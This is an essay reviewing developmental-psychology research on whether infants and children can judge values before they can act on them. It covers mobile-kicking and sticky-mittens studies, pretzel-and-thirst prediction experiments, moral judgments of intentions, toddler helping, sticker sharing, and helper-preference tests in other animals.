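By two or three months, infants can also control something they see. In an experiment that Rovee and Rovee introduced in 1969, an infant with a ribbon tied to one leg lies in a crib under a mobile. In the usual procedure, as described in *Making the World Behave*, the researcher first connects the ribbon to an empty stand and counts the infant's kicks for three minutes. The researcher then connects the ribbon to the mobile for nine minutes, so that the more the infant kicks, the more the mobile moves. For the last three minutes, the researcher reconnects the ribbon to the empty stand. Infants kick more once their kicks move the mobile.

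Psychologists disagree about what the extra kicking means. As *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* (2026) explains, an artificial agent with no model of cause and effect could produce the same increase. An infant might be repeating whatever she was doing when something pleasant happened. Some researchers therefore look at what she does after they disconnect the mobile. If she kicks even more for a while and then gives up, she may have expected her kicks to work. According to *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, recordings of three-month-olds' brain responses to the disconnection also suggest that they expected the mobile to move.

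The experiment has worked many times in infants' homes, but Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm*, consider it less dependable in the laboratory. Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Infants in Control*, object that such studies test whether infants respond to a connection between movement and effect but neglect whether infants control the movement. They showed 45 infants aged 6 to 10 months a screen on which a plain surface hid a picture. The infants could "scratch" the surface away by looking at it.

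A three-month-old who kicks more and gets more movement from the mobile has reached the lowest level of agency. That level doesn't require her to understand that she is moving the mobile, and nobody has settled whether she does.

### From cloths to plans

According to *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020), infants begin to reach for things on purpose at four to six months. At seven or eight months, they start to shape their hands to fit an object before touching it.

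Infants begin to use one thing to get another at about the same time. In experiments that Peter Willatts published in 1999, a toy lay out of reach on the far end of a cloth. Six-month-olds took hold of the cloth but mostly played with it, and when the toy came within reach, it seemed to be by accident. By eight months, infants pulled the cloth while watching the toy and then picked the toy up. Gerson, Mahajan and colleagues (2015), in *Shifting goals*, describe this kind of change as a shift of attention from the means to the more distant goal. An infant who looks at the toy as she pulls is probably pulling to get it, which is close to the stricter definition of a goal-directed action.

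According to Van den Berg and Gredebäck, children first make plans of several steps and first use tools between their first and second birthdays. These early plans are short. The toddlers in Chen and Siegler's experiment often reached for the toy with a bare hand even though a suitable tool lay in front of them.

Children begin to plan for later in the preschool years. *Preschoolers' Current Desires Warp Their Choices for the Future* (Atance and Meltzoff, 2006) describes two tests of this ability. In one, the child can have one sticker now or two later. In the other, the child chooses something to take along, and a good choice is a toy that will prevent boredom. In both tests, four- and five-year-olds tended to choose with their future selves in mind.

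The sticker test is usually treated as a measure of self-control, but it is hard to say whether it measures children's agency or what they want, because the same choice can reflect either. A child who takes one sticker now instead of two later may want two but be unable to wait, which is a failure of agency. She may also care less about stickers she will get later, in which case she is getting what she wants.

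### Thirsty today, thirsty tomorrow

A two-year-old who screams for the red cup and refuses the blue one knows what she wants at that moment. Knowing what she will want later is harder, and Atance and Meltzoff tested this with 48 children aged three to five. They gave half of the children pretzels during a story, and these children ate about 23 pretzel sticks each, which made them thirsty. The experimenter then asked some of the children whether they would like pretzels or water now, and asked others to pretend that they were coming back the next day to play with marbles and to say which they would like then.

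| Children | Asked about | Chose pretzels | Chose water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not eaten pretzels | Now | 10 | 2 |
| Had not eaten pretzels | Tomorrow | 10 | 2 |
| Had eaten pretzels | Now | 3 | 9 |
| Had eaten pretzels | Tomorrow | 1 | 11 |

The thirsty children chose for tomorrow as if they would still be thirsty. Seven of the eight who had correctly answered both questions about the meaning of "tomorrow" still chose water, so misunderstanding the word does not explain their choice. Five-year-olds did no better than three-year-olds, though each age group was small.

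Atance and Meltzoff used the other group to infer what the thirsty children had preferred before they ate, so a few of the children who chose water may have wanted it all along. A later experiment by Caitlin Mahy avoided this problem by asking each child three times. *“These pretzels are making me thirsty” so I’ll have water tomorrow* reports that most chose pretzels at first, water once they were thirsty, and pretzels again after a drink.

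Young children can mispredict what a thirsty person will want tomorrow even when they have not been made thirsty themselves, which suggests that the error is not simply due to a strong feeling of their own crowding out other thoughts. In *What will you want tomorrow?* (Martin-Ordas and Atance, 2021), an experimenter told 144 children aged three to five that she liked crisps more than water. She told about half of them that she had also just eaten a whole bag and was very thirsty. The children themselves had eaten nothing salty. Those who heard that she was thirsty predicted that she would want water tomorrow about as often as they predicted that she would want it now, whereas adults correctly predicted that she would want crisps again tomorrow. When the experimenter did not mention being thirsty, children easily predicted that she would want crisps.

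The children's own thirst therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Martin-Ordas and Atance think young children do not fully understand how thirst comes and goes. Both causes may contribute, because in another study they review, thirsty children predicted a thirsty experimenter's future wants better than their own but did not reliably get either right.

Young children also have trouble with wants they no longer have or don't yet have. Martin-Ordas and Atance describe an experiment in which children ate a snack until they were full and then had to say whether they had been hungry before eating. Four-year-olds could do this, but three-year-olds could not. In another study, children chose between items such as Kool-Aid and coffee for themselves now and as grown-ups, and only the five-year-olds predicted their adult preferences better than chance.

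The precedence claim has the order wrong for wants beyond the present moment. Children pull cloths to get toys before their first birthday and use simple tools before their second. Yet three-year-olds cannot reliably say whether they were hungry before a snack, and most five-year-olds misjudge what they will want to drink the next day. Adults make a milder version of this mistake when they shop for food while hungry, so people may never become very reliable at predicting their own wants. The claim does better for present wants, but having a present want is evaluation only in the weakest sense.

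### Wants that come from choosing

People sometimes prefer an option because they chose it. Adults who have to choose between two things they like equally tend to like the rejected one less afterwards. Many psychologists explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having passed up something good, which people relieve by deciding that it was not so good. Silver and colleagues (2020), in *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking*, looked for the same effect in 189 infants too young to talk. Across seven experiments, infants who had picked one of two options later avoided the other.

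Experiments of this kind face a statistical objection. Suppose an infant slightly prefers some toys to others from the start, and she picks toy A over toy B. The researcher then offers her B and a new toy, C. If every order of preference among the three toys was equally likely at the start, three of the six possible orders put A above B, and two of those three also put C above B. She will therefore take C two times in three, even though her liking for B has not changed. Her first choice showed only that B was probably not her favourite. Silver and colleagues report that their infants' choices reflected a real change in preference, not attitudes they already had.

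A blind choice avoids the objection, because a child who cannot see what she is picking cannot be following an earlier preference. In *Cognitive dissonance from 2 years of age*, Grosse Wiesmann, Kampis and colleagues (2022) offered 200 children aged 16 to 36 months a blind choice between two toys. Afterwards, children over 26 months preferred the toy they had chosen to a neutral toy, and the neutral toy to the one they had discarded. For younger children, the data counted against any such effect. The researchers had expected the change to accompany children's growing sense of self, but it did not.

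The two teams disagree about children under two. Choosing may affect what infants like only when they can see both options, or one of the results may not hold up. The repeated tests with helper puppets are weak evidence against the idea that infants come to like whatever they pick. If they did, they should keep picking the same puppet, but the infants Nighbor and colleagues tested did not.

If Silver and colleagues are right, some of an infant's wants come from her own actions. An observer who saw her push away the toy she had rejected would conclude that she knew what she wanted, even though she had no preference a minute earlier. But not all early wants can arise this way, because a newborn who has never chosen her mother over another woman still works to hear her mother's voice.

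### Do infants have to act before they can understand goals?

Social evaluation requires an infant to recognize what someone is trying to do, since the helper on the hill is helpful only if the climber wants to go up. Some psychologists think infants learn to recognize other people's goals only by pursuing goals of their own. If they are right, social evaluation cannot come before agency.

The usual test comes from a 1998 study by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. An actor repeatedly reaches for one toy, for example a bear on the left, and ignores another, a ball on the right. The toys then swap places. An infant who thinks the actor wants the bear should look longer when the actor reaches to the old place and takes the ball than when the actor reaches to the new place and takes the bear. Infants of six and nine months do so. Three-month-olds, who cannot yet pick things up, look at both reaches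 for about the same time.

Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) gave three-month-olds Velcro-covered mittens that let them pick up toys by swatting them. Half of the infants practised for 200 seconds before watching the display, and the other half practised afterwards. The infants who practised first looked longer when the actor switched to the new toy, and the others did not. Two later experiments found the same difference, and in both, infants who only watched someone else move the toys did not learn what the trained infants learned. This looks like good evidence that the ability to act develops first.

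But the infants may not have learned much about acting. Van den Berg and Gredebäck reviewed the studies that followed and found only weak evidence that mittens improve infants' own reaching. They noted a paradox, since the effect of training on movement is supposed to cause its effect on understanding, yet the effect on understanding seems more solid. Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) later assigned 96 Swedish three-month-olds to two weeks of practice with mittens, two weeks of watching a parent move the toys, or no training in *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*. The mittens did not help infants reach successfully.

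*Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* (Liu, Brooks and Spelke, 2019) raises another difficulty. Trained infants recognise the actor's goal only if she wears the same mittens and reaches for the same toys as in training, which is odd if they have acquired a general idea of a goal. They also know something the training didn't teach them. After practising only direct reaches, they look longer when someone still reaches in an arc after a barrier has been removed. Liu and colleagues suspect that the infants already understood something about action, and that the mittens made reaching easier to follow because the toy moved as soon as the hand touched it.

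Liu and colleagues tested 152 three-month-olds who had no training. The infants watched an actor reach over a barrier to a ball. The researchers then removed the barrier, and the actor reached either straight to the ball or in the old, now unnecessary arc. When the actor picked the ball up, infants had at most a weak tendency to look longer at the arc. When the ball lit up and made a sound as the actor touched it, they looked at the arc for 15.4 seconds and at the direct reach for 12.4. Infants who had first seen the arc with no barrier in the way looked at it slightly less afterwards, so a liking for curved movements does not explain the result. The effect disappeared when the hand stopped just short of the ball and the light came on half a second later. A replication with 52 of these infants again found the effect when the ball lit up on contact, and again found none when the hand stopped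 short and the light was delayed.

It was still unclear why three-month-olds fail the Woodward display even when the toys light up. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, point out that the display is ambiguous. An actor who keeps reaching for the bear on the left might want the bear, or might want to touch the place on the left. Older infants assume that people reach for objects, but three-month-olds may not. In the original arrangement, infants looked equally long at each kind of reach (22.0 seconds). But when the actor followed the same toy to different places, infants expected her to keep reaching for that toy. When she always reached to the same place, whichever toy was there, they expected her to return to that place. They had no such expectations when the actor's movements were passive.

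*Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2023) combined the original data from 650 infants in eight articles on the subject. Infants' responses depended most on whether the action visibly changed something on contact and whether its goal was clear. In displays like Woodward's, clear evidence of the goal added about 3.4 seconds to infants' extra looking at the unexpected reach (90% interval 0.6 to 6.5). Training with mittens added about 1.0 second (−1.0 to 3.1).

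The comparison is less secure than 650 infants would suggest, because only three conditions in Liu and Almeida's data, with 60 infants in total, made the goal clear in this way. Of those 60 infants, 48 came from Woo's experiments, which Liu helped to run. The estimate for mittens is also compatible with a real benefit. The evidence indicates that training can help, but that three-month-olds can recognise some goals without it.

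Infants can also act before they can reach. Liu and colleagues describe their participants as unable to change objects through intentional action, yet infants of the same age kick to make a mobile move. An infant could have learned from kicking that a movement can make something happen, and then applied that idea to the similar case of another person's hand touching a ball and making it light up. Ruling this out would require testing infants who had never had such control, and they would be hard to find because newborns can already control sounds by sucking.

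Acting continues to affect understanding later on. *Looking Ahead* reports that infants' ability to anticipate where a grasping hand is going develops closely in step with their own ability to grasp. Both abilities could simply improve with age, so Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026) restricted infants' hand movements in *Exploring 12‐Month‐Old Infants' Processing of Other People's Manual Actions*. The 48 one-year-olds watched an adult reach towards a large and a small object, sometimes with the infants' hands free and sometimes with their fingers held so that they could not pinch. When their fingers were held, infants with better fine motor skills looked less at the object that suited the adult's grip. Skilled infants seem to use their own ability to grasp when they watch someone else grasp.

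The mittens experiments therefore don't rule out early social evaluation, but an infant may know that a woman wants the bear without caring whether she gets it.

### Comparing a choice with a chain of steps

Even accurate ages for when children pass tests of evaluation and agency would not settle which ability comes first, because researchers score the two differently. An infant passes a test of evaluation by choosing one of two things, but a child often has to complete several steps to pass a test of agency, such as noticing a chair, dragging it to a shelf, climbing up and taking hold of an object.

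Suppose a child gets any single step right 80% of the time, whether the step is a judgment or an action. If a test of judgment has one step and a test of action has four, she will pass the first 80% of the time but the second only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), because she has to get all four steps right. An observer would conclude that she judges well and acts badly, though she is equally good at both.

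A two-way choice widens the gap between judging and acting because guessing raises children's scores on the judging task. A child who knows the answer in 60% of trials and guesses in the rest will be right in 60% plus half of the remaining 40%, or 80%. Guessing between two options doesn't help a child get a rabbit off a high shelf.

| How often the child gets a step right | Two-way choice, guessing when unsure | One step, no guessing | Four steps, no guessing |
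|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| 80% | 90% | 80% | 41% |
| 95% | 98% | 95% | 81% |

The calculation assumes that success at one step does not make success at the next more likely, and that the child gets only one try at each step. In ordinary life she can often try again. A child who succeeds on 80% of her tries will complete four steps 85% of the time if she gets a second try at each. Laboratory tests that stop after the first mistake may therefore make children seem less capable than they are at home.

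Children also do poorly at judgments that involve several steps. To choose well for tomorrow, a thirsty child has to realise that her thirst will pass, remember that she usually prefers pretzels and set aside how much she wants water now. Only one of the 12 thirsty children in Atance and Meltzoff's study chose pretzels. The 11-month-olds who watched two rabbits had a similar difficulty when one rabbit acted out of character.

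A fairer comparison would use the same action and the same number of options for both abilities. For instance, a researcher could give an infant two cloths to pull. To test agency, the researcher would place a toy on one cloth and an identical toy just beside the other, so that only one cloth brings a toy when pulled. To test whether the infant knows what she wants, the researcher would place a toy she had preferred on earlier days on one cloth and a different toy on the other, and see which cloth she pulled. An infant who guessed would be right half the time on either test. If the precedence claim is true, infants at some age should reliably pull the cloth with the toy they prefer in the second test but still often pull the empty cloth in the first.

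That experiment could only include infants who can already pull, and every other behavioural test of evaluation has a similar limit. Researchers learn what infants prefer from how they suck, turn their eyes, reach or speak, so these tests could not detect an evaluation that came before all control of movement. Brain recordings do not currently solve this problem because, as Moon and colleagues point out, they can show that a newborn recognises her mother's voice but not whether she likes it.

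## What older children judge and what they do

Once children can talk, researchers can test their moral judgment directly by asking whether an act is wrong. Researchers can also compare what a child says is right with what she does in the same situation. This is a fairer test of whether judgment develops before the ability to act than comparing her choice of puppet with her attempts to get a toy off a shelf.

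### Fifteen broken cups

Jean Piaget began this line of research in 1932 with pairs of stories. In one pair, a well-meaning child accidentally breaks 15 cups and a disobedient child breaks one. According to *Preschoolers Focus on Others’ Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, younger children tended to call the first child naughtier. They did not judge by what each child had meant to do until they were eight to ten. Piaget also found that younger children thought a large accidental ink stain was worse than a tiny deliberate one.

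Piaget thought that young children learn what is wrong from what adults punish, and that adults mostly punish bad results. He thought children start to judge by intentions when they deal with other children as equals and have to see things from their side. In his words, judging by intentions "presupposes cooperation and mutual respect". On this theory, a child has to cooperate with others as equals before she can judge them by their intentions, which is the reverse of the precedence claim.

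Later researchers found that Piaget's stories had made children look less capable than they are. *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* reports that even three-year-olds can take intentions into account when the task is easier to follow. The psychologist Judith Smetana found in 1981 that by the same age children also distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, so they know more than which acts get them into trouble. A rule against hitting is moral because hitting hurts someone, whereas a rule about where to hang coats is a convention that a school could change.

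Children's judgments still change a great deal after that. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, tested 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. Each child heard two stories. In one pair, Jack throws a ball towards the box where it belongs but breaks his mother's mirror, and Cliff throws a ball at the mirror but it lands in the box. The experimenter checked that the child knew what each boy had wanted and what had happened, then asked whether each boy was "a bad, naughty boy" and whether he should be punished.

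Between the ages of four and eight, condemnation of accidents fell by about 40 percentage points, while condemnation of failed attempts rose by about 20. Four-year-olds already gave some weight to intentions. They condemned failed attempts 45% of the time, compared with 17% for a harmless act in a separate check. But some of them found the stories hard to follow. In that check, most of their errors were denials that a boy had wanted to break a mirror, although the story said he did.

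The order of the stories also affected the children's judgments. On the first story they heard, older children were more forgiving of accidents than younger ones but no harsher on failed attempts. On the second, they were harsher on failed attempts but no more forgiving of accidents. These judgments were not very robust, since a child's verdict on Cliff depended partly on whether she had just heard about Jack.

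Children also came to treat naughtiness and punishment as different questions. Four-year-olds did not distinguish between them, but the distinction appeared at five and grew each year until eight. Counting only each child's first answer, 34% called the boy who had an accident naughty, but 53% wanted him punished. For failed attempts, 77% called the boy naughty and 56% wanted him punished. Adults show a similar pattern. They tend to think that two nannies who leave a baby in a hot car have acted equally wrongly, but they would punish the one whose baby dies much more severely.

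Cushman and colleagues conclude that children first learn to judge naughtiness by intention, and that this later restrains their views about punishment. If so, children's idea of what makes an act wrong is still changing in the early school years, and better memory or a better understanding of other people's minds cannot fully explain the change.

### How the question changes the answer

Some of the best-known evidence that children judge by outcomes came from a badly worded question. *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew, 2016) repeated parts of two earlier studies, this time with 138 children and 31 adults. In one story, Kevin wants to scare his friend Rob with a tarantula but gives him a puppy by mistake. The earlier researchers had asked, "Is it okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy?" The sensible answer is yes, whatever Kevin intended.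 Nobes and colleagues asked this kind of question about half of the stories, and for the other half they asked whether the character was good, bad or just okay.

| Age group | Judged by outcome when asked about the act | Judged by outcome when asked about the person |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 years | 97% | 46% |
| 5–6 years | 95% | 29% |
| 7–8 years | 95% | 16% |
| Adults | 98% | 12% |

The adults' answers show that the original question was flawed. If it measured moral maturity, nearly all of the adults would be less mature than the average five-year-old who answered the new question. But judgments still change with age when the question is about the person. The youngest children judged by outcome in nearly half of their answers, and the oldest in about a sixth. The criticism also does not apply to the main result of Cushman and colleagues, who asked whether the boy himself was naughty. Question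 wording explains why some studies found almost no concern for intentions, but not the whole change between ages four and eight.

Questions about punishment have a different problem, which is that children may answer by predicting what parents will do. A child may say that Jack should be punished because she expects his mother to find a broken mirror and not believe it was an accident. When a child's answer about punishment followed the outcome, Nobes and colleagues asked what the parents should do if they found out what the character had meant to do. Four- and five-year-olds changed their answer 75 times out of 104. Some may have changed it only because the new question reminded them of the intention, but the result still suggests that children's answers about punishment are partly predictions about parents. This might explain some of the gap that Cushman and colleagues found between children's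 answers about punishment and their answers about naughtiness.

Children who condemn someone for an accident may also be blaming carelessness. *The influence of negligence, intention, and outcome on children's moral judgments* varied how careful the characters were and tested 139 people, from three-year-olds to adults. Intention had the most influence at every age, but people also judged well-meaning characters by how careless they had been. Throwing a ball near a mirror is careless, so a four-year-old has some reason to call Jack naughty.

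Some psychologists think moral evaluation develops in a U shape. *Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation* describes this pattern, in which infants and older children consider intentions when they evaluate others but preschoolers often do not. The evidence for infants comes from experiments like one by Kiley Hamlin, in which eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that tried to help and failed over one that succeeded without meaning well. If infants do consider intentions, preschoolers probably fail because answering questions is hard. But the infant evidence relies largely on the same choice between characters that produced no preference in ManyBabies 4. Without the infant evidence, the pattern is a gradual improvement that starts at about age three.

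### Who helped?

A child who approves of helping needs some idea of what helping is. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025) tested whether children understand helping as acting with the goal of raising another agent's utility, for example by making a task easier. Utility is the benefit an agent gets from an action minus the effort it takes. On this definition, the helper's goal includes the other agent's goal. Other researchers have proposed that infants have a simpler idea and see the helper on the hill as copying the climber, since both move upwards.

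In the first experiment, 24 twelve-month-olds watched a yellow circle take a long route around a wall to reach a strawberry. When a green square was present, it opened a door so that the circle could take a short cut. Later, two doors blocked the way. If infants thought that the square wanted to make the trip easier, they should have looked longer when it opened the door to the longer route than when it opened the door to the shorter one. They looked for 20.8 and 17.8 seconds respectively, which is slight evidence that they had no expectation.

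The infants may have thought that opening either door was helpful, so in the second experiment the square moved either an obstacle in the circle's path or one that was in nobody's way. Another 24 infants looked for about 16 seconds in both cases. This result was about nine times as probable if infants had no expectation as if they had one.

A third experiment showed that infants understood where the circle was going and expected it to take the easy way. The square always cleared the path, and the circle then either went straight to the strawberry or took a pointless detour. Infants looked at the detour for 17.3 seconds and at the direct route for 10.0 seconds. But they showed no sign of expecting the square to make the circle's way easier.

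In experiments by Pepe and colleagues, infants only two or three months older did expect a helper to move a wall for the ball it had helped before. That wall blocked the ball completely, so infants may understand help that makes a goal possible before they understand help that only saves effort. Either way, the results at 12 months make it harder to believe that 6-month-olds like the helper on the hill because they understand that it is helping.

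The same researchers then tested 64 three-year-olds over video calls, using a character called a kobo that collects apples. In one task, children helped the kobo by saying which of two rocks to move. One rock blocked a nearer gap in a wall and the other blocked a farther gap. With one apple behind the nearer gap, 59% of choices opened the shorter path, and with an apple behind each gap, 45% did. Neither figure was reliably different from chance. In the other task, two new kobos each moved a rock, and the child said which one had helped. Children picked the right one 61% of the time when the other kobo had moved an irrelevant rock, and 64% when it had blocked the way. Both were slightly but reliably better than chance.

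Children were about ten percentage points better at recognising help than at giving it, although both tasks offered two options and neither needed any physical skill. This is consistent with the precedence claim, but an important difference between the tasks could also matter. Whichever rock the child moved, the kobo could reach an apple, so even the "wrong" choice helped. When children judged the other kobos, only one of them had made the trip easier. A closer comparison would ask children to judge between a kobo that opened the short path and one that opened the long path.

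The judging task also always came second, and children in pilot tests did better on it when it did. Their judgment was not very reliable either. When one kobo had moved an irrelevant rock, 33 of the 64 children first answered that both had helped.

### Handing back a dropped clothespin

Toddlers start helping long before they can answer such questions. *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006) tested whether 24 children, all 18 months old, would help an adult who ran into trouble. In one task, he accidentally dropped a marker and reached for it without success. In the control version, he threw the marker down on purpose. There were ten such problems, and each child saw five in which the adult needed help and five in the control version.

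Children helped reliably in six of the ten tasks, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They handed back things the experimenter had dropped, opened a cabinet when his hands were full and finished a stack of books when he failed to. They took about five seconds on average to help, and in 84% of cases they did so before he had looked at them or said anything about his problem. He never thanked or rewarded them.

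Warneken and Tomasello (2007), in *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*, gave those six tasks to 24 younger children. Eighteen helped at least once, but the children helped reliably only when an object was out of reach, and then on just 39% of trials. The statistical tests were one-sided, and the result for dropped clothespins would not be significant in a two-sided test. When a spoon fell into a box, some children reached through the same small hole as the adult and did not think of the flap at the side. They may have wanted to help without knowing how, or may not have understood what the adult was trying to do.

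It is less clear why toddlers help. They might care about the adult's problem or enjoy joining in. The control versions rule out the possibility that they simply like picking things up, because the children left the marker where it was when the adult had thrown it away. Warneken and Tomasello argue that 18-month-olds are too young to have had much verbal encouragement to help. However, *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* (Kärtner and Köster, 2024) describes a cross-cultural study in which mothers were already asking children in their second year to do things. Some mothers saw helping as the child's choice and asked with pleas and explanations. Others saw it as a duty and gave insistent instructions, and their children seemed to help more out of a sense of responsibility for shared chores. If adults shape helping this early, some helping could begin as a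 response to adults' requests, and children could come to value it later.

Whatever their motive, children help well before they can reliably put moral judgments into words. Children of 14 to 18 months hand back a dropped object, while three-year-olds are only a little better than chance at saying which kobo helped. Toddlers also distinguish accidents from deliberate acts when deciding whether to pick something up, years before they reliably do so when judging who is naughty. But judging naughtiness is harder, because a child has to disregard the broken mirror to excuse Jack, while a toddler returning the marker needs only to see that the man wants it.

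### Four stickers

Sharing allows a closer comparison, because researchers can measure what children give and what they say they should give on the same scale. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won’t*, gave 102 children aged three to eight four stickers each. Fifty-eight of the children could put any number in an envelope for a child who would come to the museum later. They then got an envelope supposedly left by another child and said how many stickers that child should have shared. The other 44 said how many they should share and guessed how many another child had left for them. In a second study, 59 new children predicted how many they would give.

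| Average number of stickers out of four | 3–4 years | 5–6 years | 7–8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children gave away | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.71 |
| Children predicted they would give away | 0.94 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| Children said they should give away | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Children said another child should give them | 2.40 | 2.35 | 1.90 |
| Children guessed another child had given them | 2.82 | 2.20 | 2.25 |

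At every age, children said they should give about half. Three- and four-year-olds gave an eighth, five- and six-year-olds just over a quarter, and only the seven- and eight-year-olds gave close to half. Among the children who had a real choice, 70% of the youngest gave less than they said another child should give, compared with 58% of the middle group and 24% of the oldest.

The youngest children's demands on others are weak evidence that they believe in fairness, because they stood to receive the stickers. Some said the other child should share because "I want to have stickers". Their statements about their own duty are more convincing, because these did not favour them. When three- and four-year-olds explained how much they should give, 90% of the classifiable answers mentioned fairness or kindness.

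The samples were small. Only 11 three- and four-year-olds had a real choice about how much to give, and a different group of children said how much they should give. But the gap for this age group is more than one sticker out of four, and it fits earlier findings that Smith and colleagues review. In one study across several cultures, three-year-olds mostly divided things equally between two dolls but kept more for themselves when they were one of the recipients.

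### Why the younger children keep them

Weak self-control is the most obvious explanation. A child may mean to share and then be unable to part with the stickers. Smith and colleagues tested this with two games. In one, children had to say "night" when they saw a sun and "day" when they saw a moon. In the other, they had to do what a toy bear asked and ignore a toy dragon. Children who did better on the sun and moon game shared slightly more, but only because they were older. Performance on the bear and dragon game was unrelated to sharing. But these games may be the wrong test, because the stickers were already in front of the child, who could keep them by doing nothing.

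The children's predictions are better evidence. If younger children intended to share equally but their self-control failed at the last moment, they should have predicted giving two stickers. Instead they predicted giving less than they thought they should. Three- and four-year-olds gave on average 1.26 fewer stickers than they said they should, and about two-thirds of that difference was already present in their predictions. Among five- and six-year-olds, about three-quarters of the difference was. The rest could be a last-minute failure of self-control or chance, since predictions and actual gifts did not differ reliably in either group.

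The children may have wanted the stickers more than they wanted to be fair. When the youngest explained why they had actually given what they did, 80% of their classifiable answers were about desires, such as wanting to keep all the stickers. Among the oldest, 81% were about fairness or kindness. But desire cannot fully explain the change with age, because older children in other studies share more than younger ones even when they lose nothing by sharing.

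Smith and colleagues therefore think that children give the norm more weight as they get older. In their view, a three-year-old knows that equal sharing is right and accepts that this applies to her, but doesn't yet treat it as a reason that counts against her wish for stickers. In support, they report that children's explanations statistically accounted for the whole link between age and sharing. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because explanations matched gifts almost perfectly (a standardised coefficient of 0.96), as one would expect if children were describing what they had just done. A child who had given no stickers, for example, could hardly say that she had shared equally. The researchers acknowledge that children may have made up their reasons afterwards.

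Better support comes from stories about other children. Four-year-olds often say that a child who hurts someone to get a toy will feel happy because he has what he wanted. By about eight, children are much more likely to say that he will feel bad. Children judging these stories have no actions of their own to justify and no stickers to lose, yet their answers change at about the same age as their sharing does.

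Older children might also share more because they care more about their reputation, since the children made their choices in front of an experimenter. But other researchers have found that older children share more even in private. Growing older doesn't permanently close the gap between what people judge to be fair and what they do. Smith and colleagues cite studies in which adults fall short of their own standards of fairness, and in one, adults seemed less generous than teenagers.

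### From infant choices to behaviour at four

If early evaluation is the beginning of moral conduct, infants who favour helpers should grow into kinder children. *Do infant sociomoral evaluation and action studies predict preschool social and behavioral adjustment?* (Tan, Mikami and Hamlin, 2018) looked for this link in 63 children who had been in at least two experiments in Hamlin's laboratory, at an average age of 12 months. Nearly all of those experiments had asked infants to reach for one of two characters. The study scored each child on how consistently they had preferred the kinder option, giving more weight to experiments in which most infants had preferred it.

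When the children were about four, their parents filled in questionnaires. The most relevant one measured callousness, with items such as whether the child cares who gets hurt when he wants something. The answers are the parents' opinions, and no researcher watched how the children behaved.

The infant scores were almost unrelated to callousness (a correlation of −0.09) and to scores on the other three questionnaires. The study had about a 92% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40, so a moderate link is unlikely, though a weak one remains possible. These figures exclude two boys with autism. When Tan and colleagues included them, the correlation with callousness became −0.25 and was just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Because that result depends on two of the 65 children, it is weak evidence about children in general.

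The paper still reports that infant scores predict callousness. After adjusting for age, sex, fussiness and other factors, and allowing the link to differ between boys and girls, the researchers found a coefficient of −0.48 (p = 0.047). But this result is easy to misread in the same way as the first version of ManyBabies 4. Tan and colleagues coded boys as 0 and girls as 1 in their analysis of the full sample. If they did the same here, −0.48 describes only the 23 boys. The previous step estimated one link for all the children and found a coefficient of −0.21, which was not reliable. The researchers also ran four such analyses, one for each questionnaire, so one p-value just under 0.05 is not surprising.

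How infants respond to another person's distress seems to be a better guide to their later behavior. Tan and colleagues review research in which ten-month-olds who showed more empathy were more likely to help and comfort others in their second year. In another study, children who disregarded other people's distress at 14 to 36 months behaved more antisocially in middle childhood and adolescence. Temperament or home life could explain both links. But these studies measured whether a child is moved by someone's distress, while reaching for a puppet shows at most which character the child prefers.

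### Knowing a value and being moved by it

Whether judgment comes before action depends on whether the child has something to lose and on how much the judgment requires. When sharing their own things, children say at three or four that they should give half, but they mostly do so only at seven or eight. Three-year-olds mostly divide things equally between two dolls, so the gap appears mainly when the child is one of the recipients. With simple helping, action comes first, since toddlers hand back dropped objects well before they can say who helped or why anyone should. Mature judgments about blame develop even later, after years of helping, sharing and quarrelling.

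Sharing is the best case for the precedence claim in this research, but it differs from the case Beren Millidge describes. Millidge's young child knows what she wants but is bad at getting it, whereas the four-year-old with the stickers gets what she wants. She also has the agentic competence to share, since she can count to two, put stickers in an envelope and predict fairly well what she will do. She knows the norm, but it has little influence on what she chooses.

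A toddler who picks up a stranger's clothespin shows the opposite pattern, because something moves her to help although she cannot state any rule about helping. Children can therefore act as if moved by a value they cannot yet put into words, and they can also know a value without being much moved by it. Being able to say what is right is poor evidence that a child will soon do it, since the delay was about four years in the case of the stickers.

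## Tests of helper preference in other animals

Millidge's argument requires judging to be easier than acting for minds in general, not only for human children. Adult animals are a useful second case because many of them are skilled agents. Tonkean macaques, a tolerant species of monkey, are an example. *Do Tonkean macaques perceive what conspecifics do and do not see?* reports that low-ranking macaques tend to go for food that a dominant rival cannot see. *An understanding of third-party friendships in a tolerant macaque* found that Tonkean macaques also know something about which other group members are friends.

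Animals that can outwit a rival should also be able to tell a helper from a hinderer, if that is the easier task. They may still not care who helps whom, so a lack of preference is better evidence about what they value than about what they can tell apart.

### Bonobos that chose the hinderer

Bonobos and chimpanzees are humans' closest living relatives, and bonobos are unusually tolerant of strangers. For *Bonobos Prefer Individuals that Hinder Others over Those that Help*, Krupenye and Hare (2018) ran four experiments with 43 bonobos at a sanctuary in Kinshasa. Most of the animals took part in more than one experiment.

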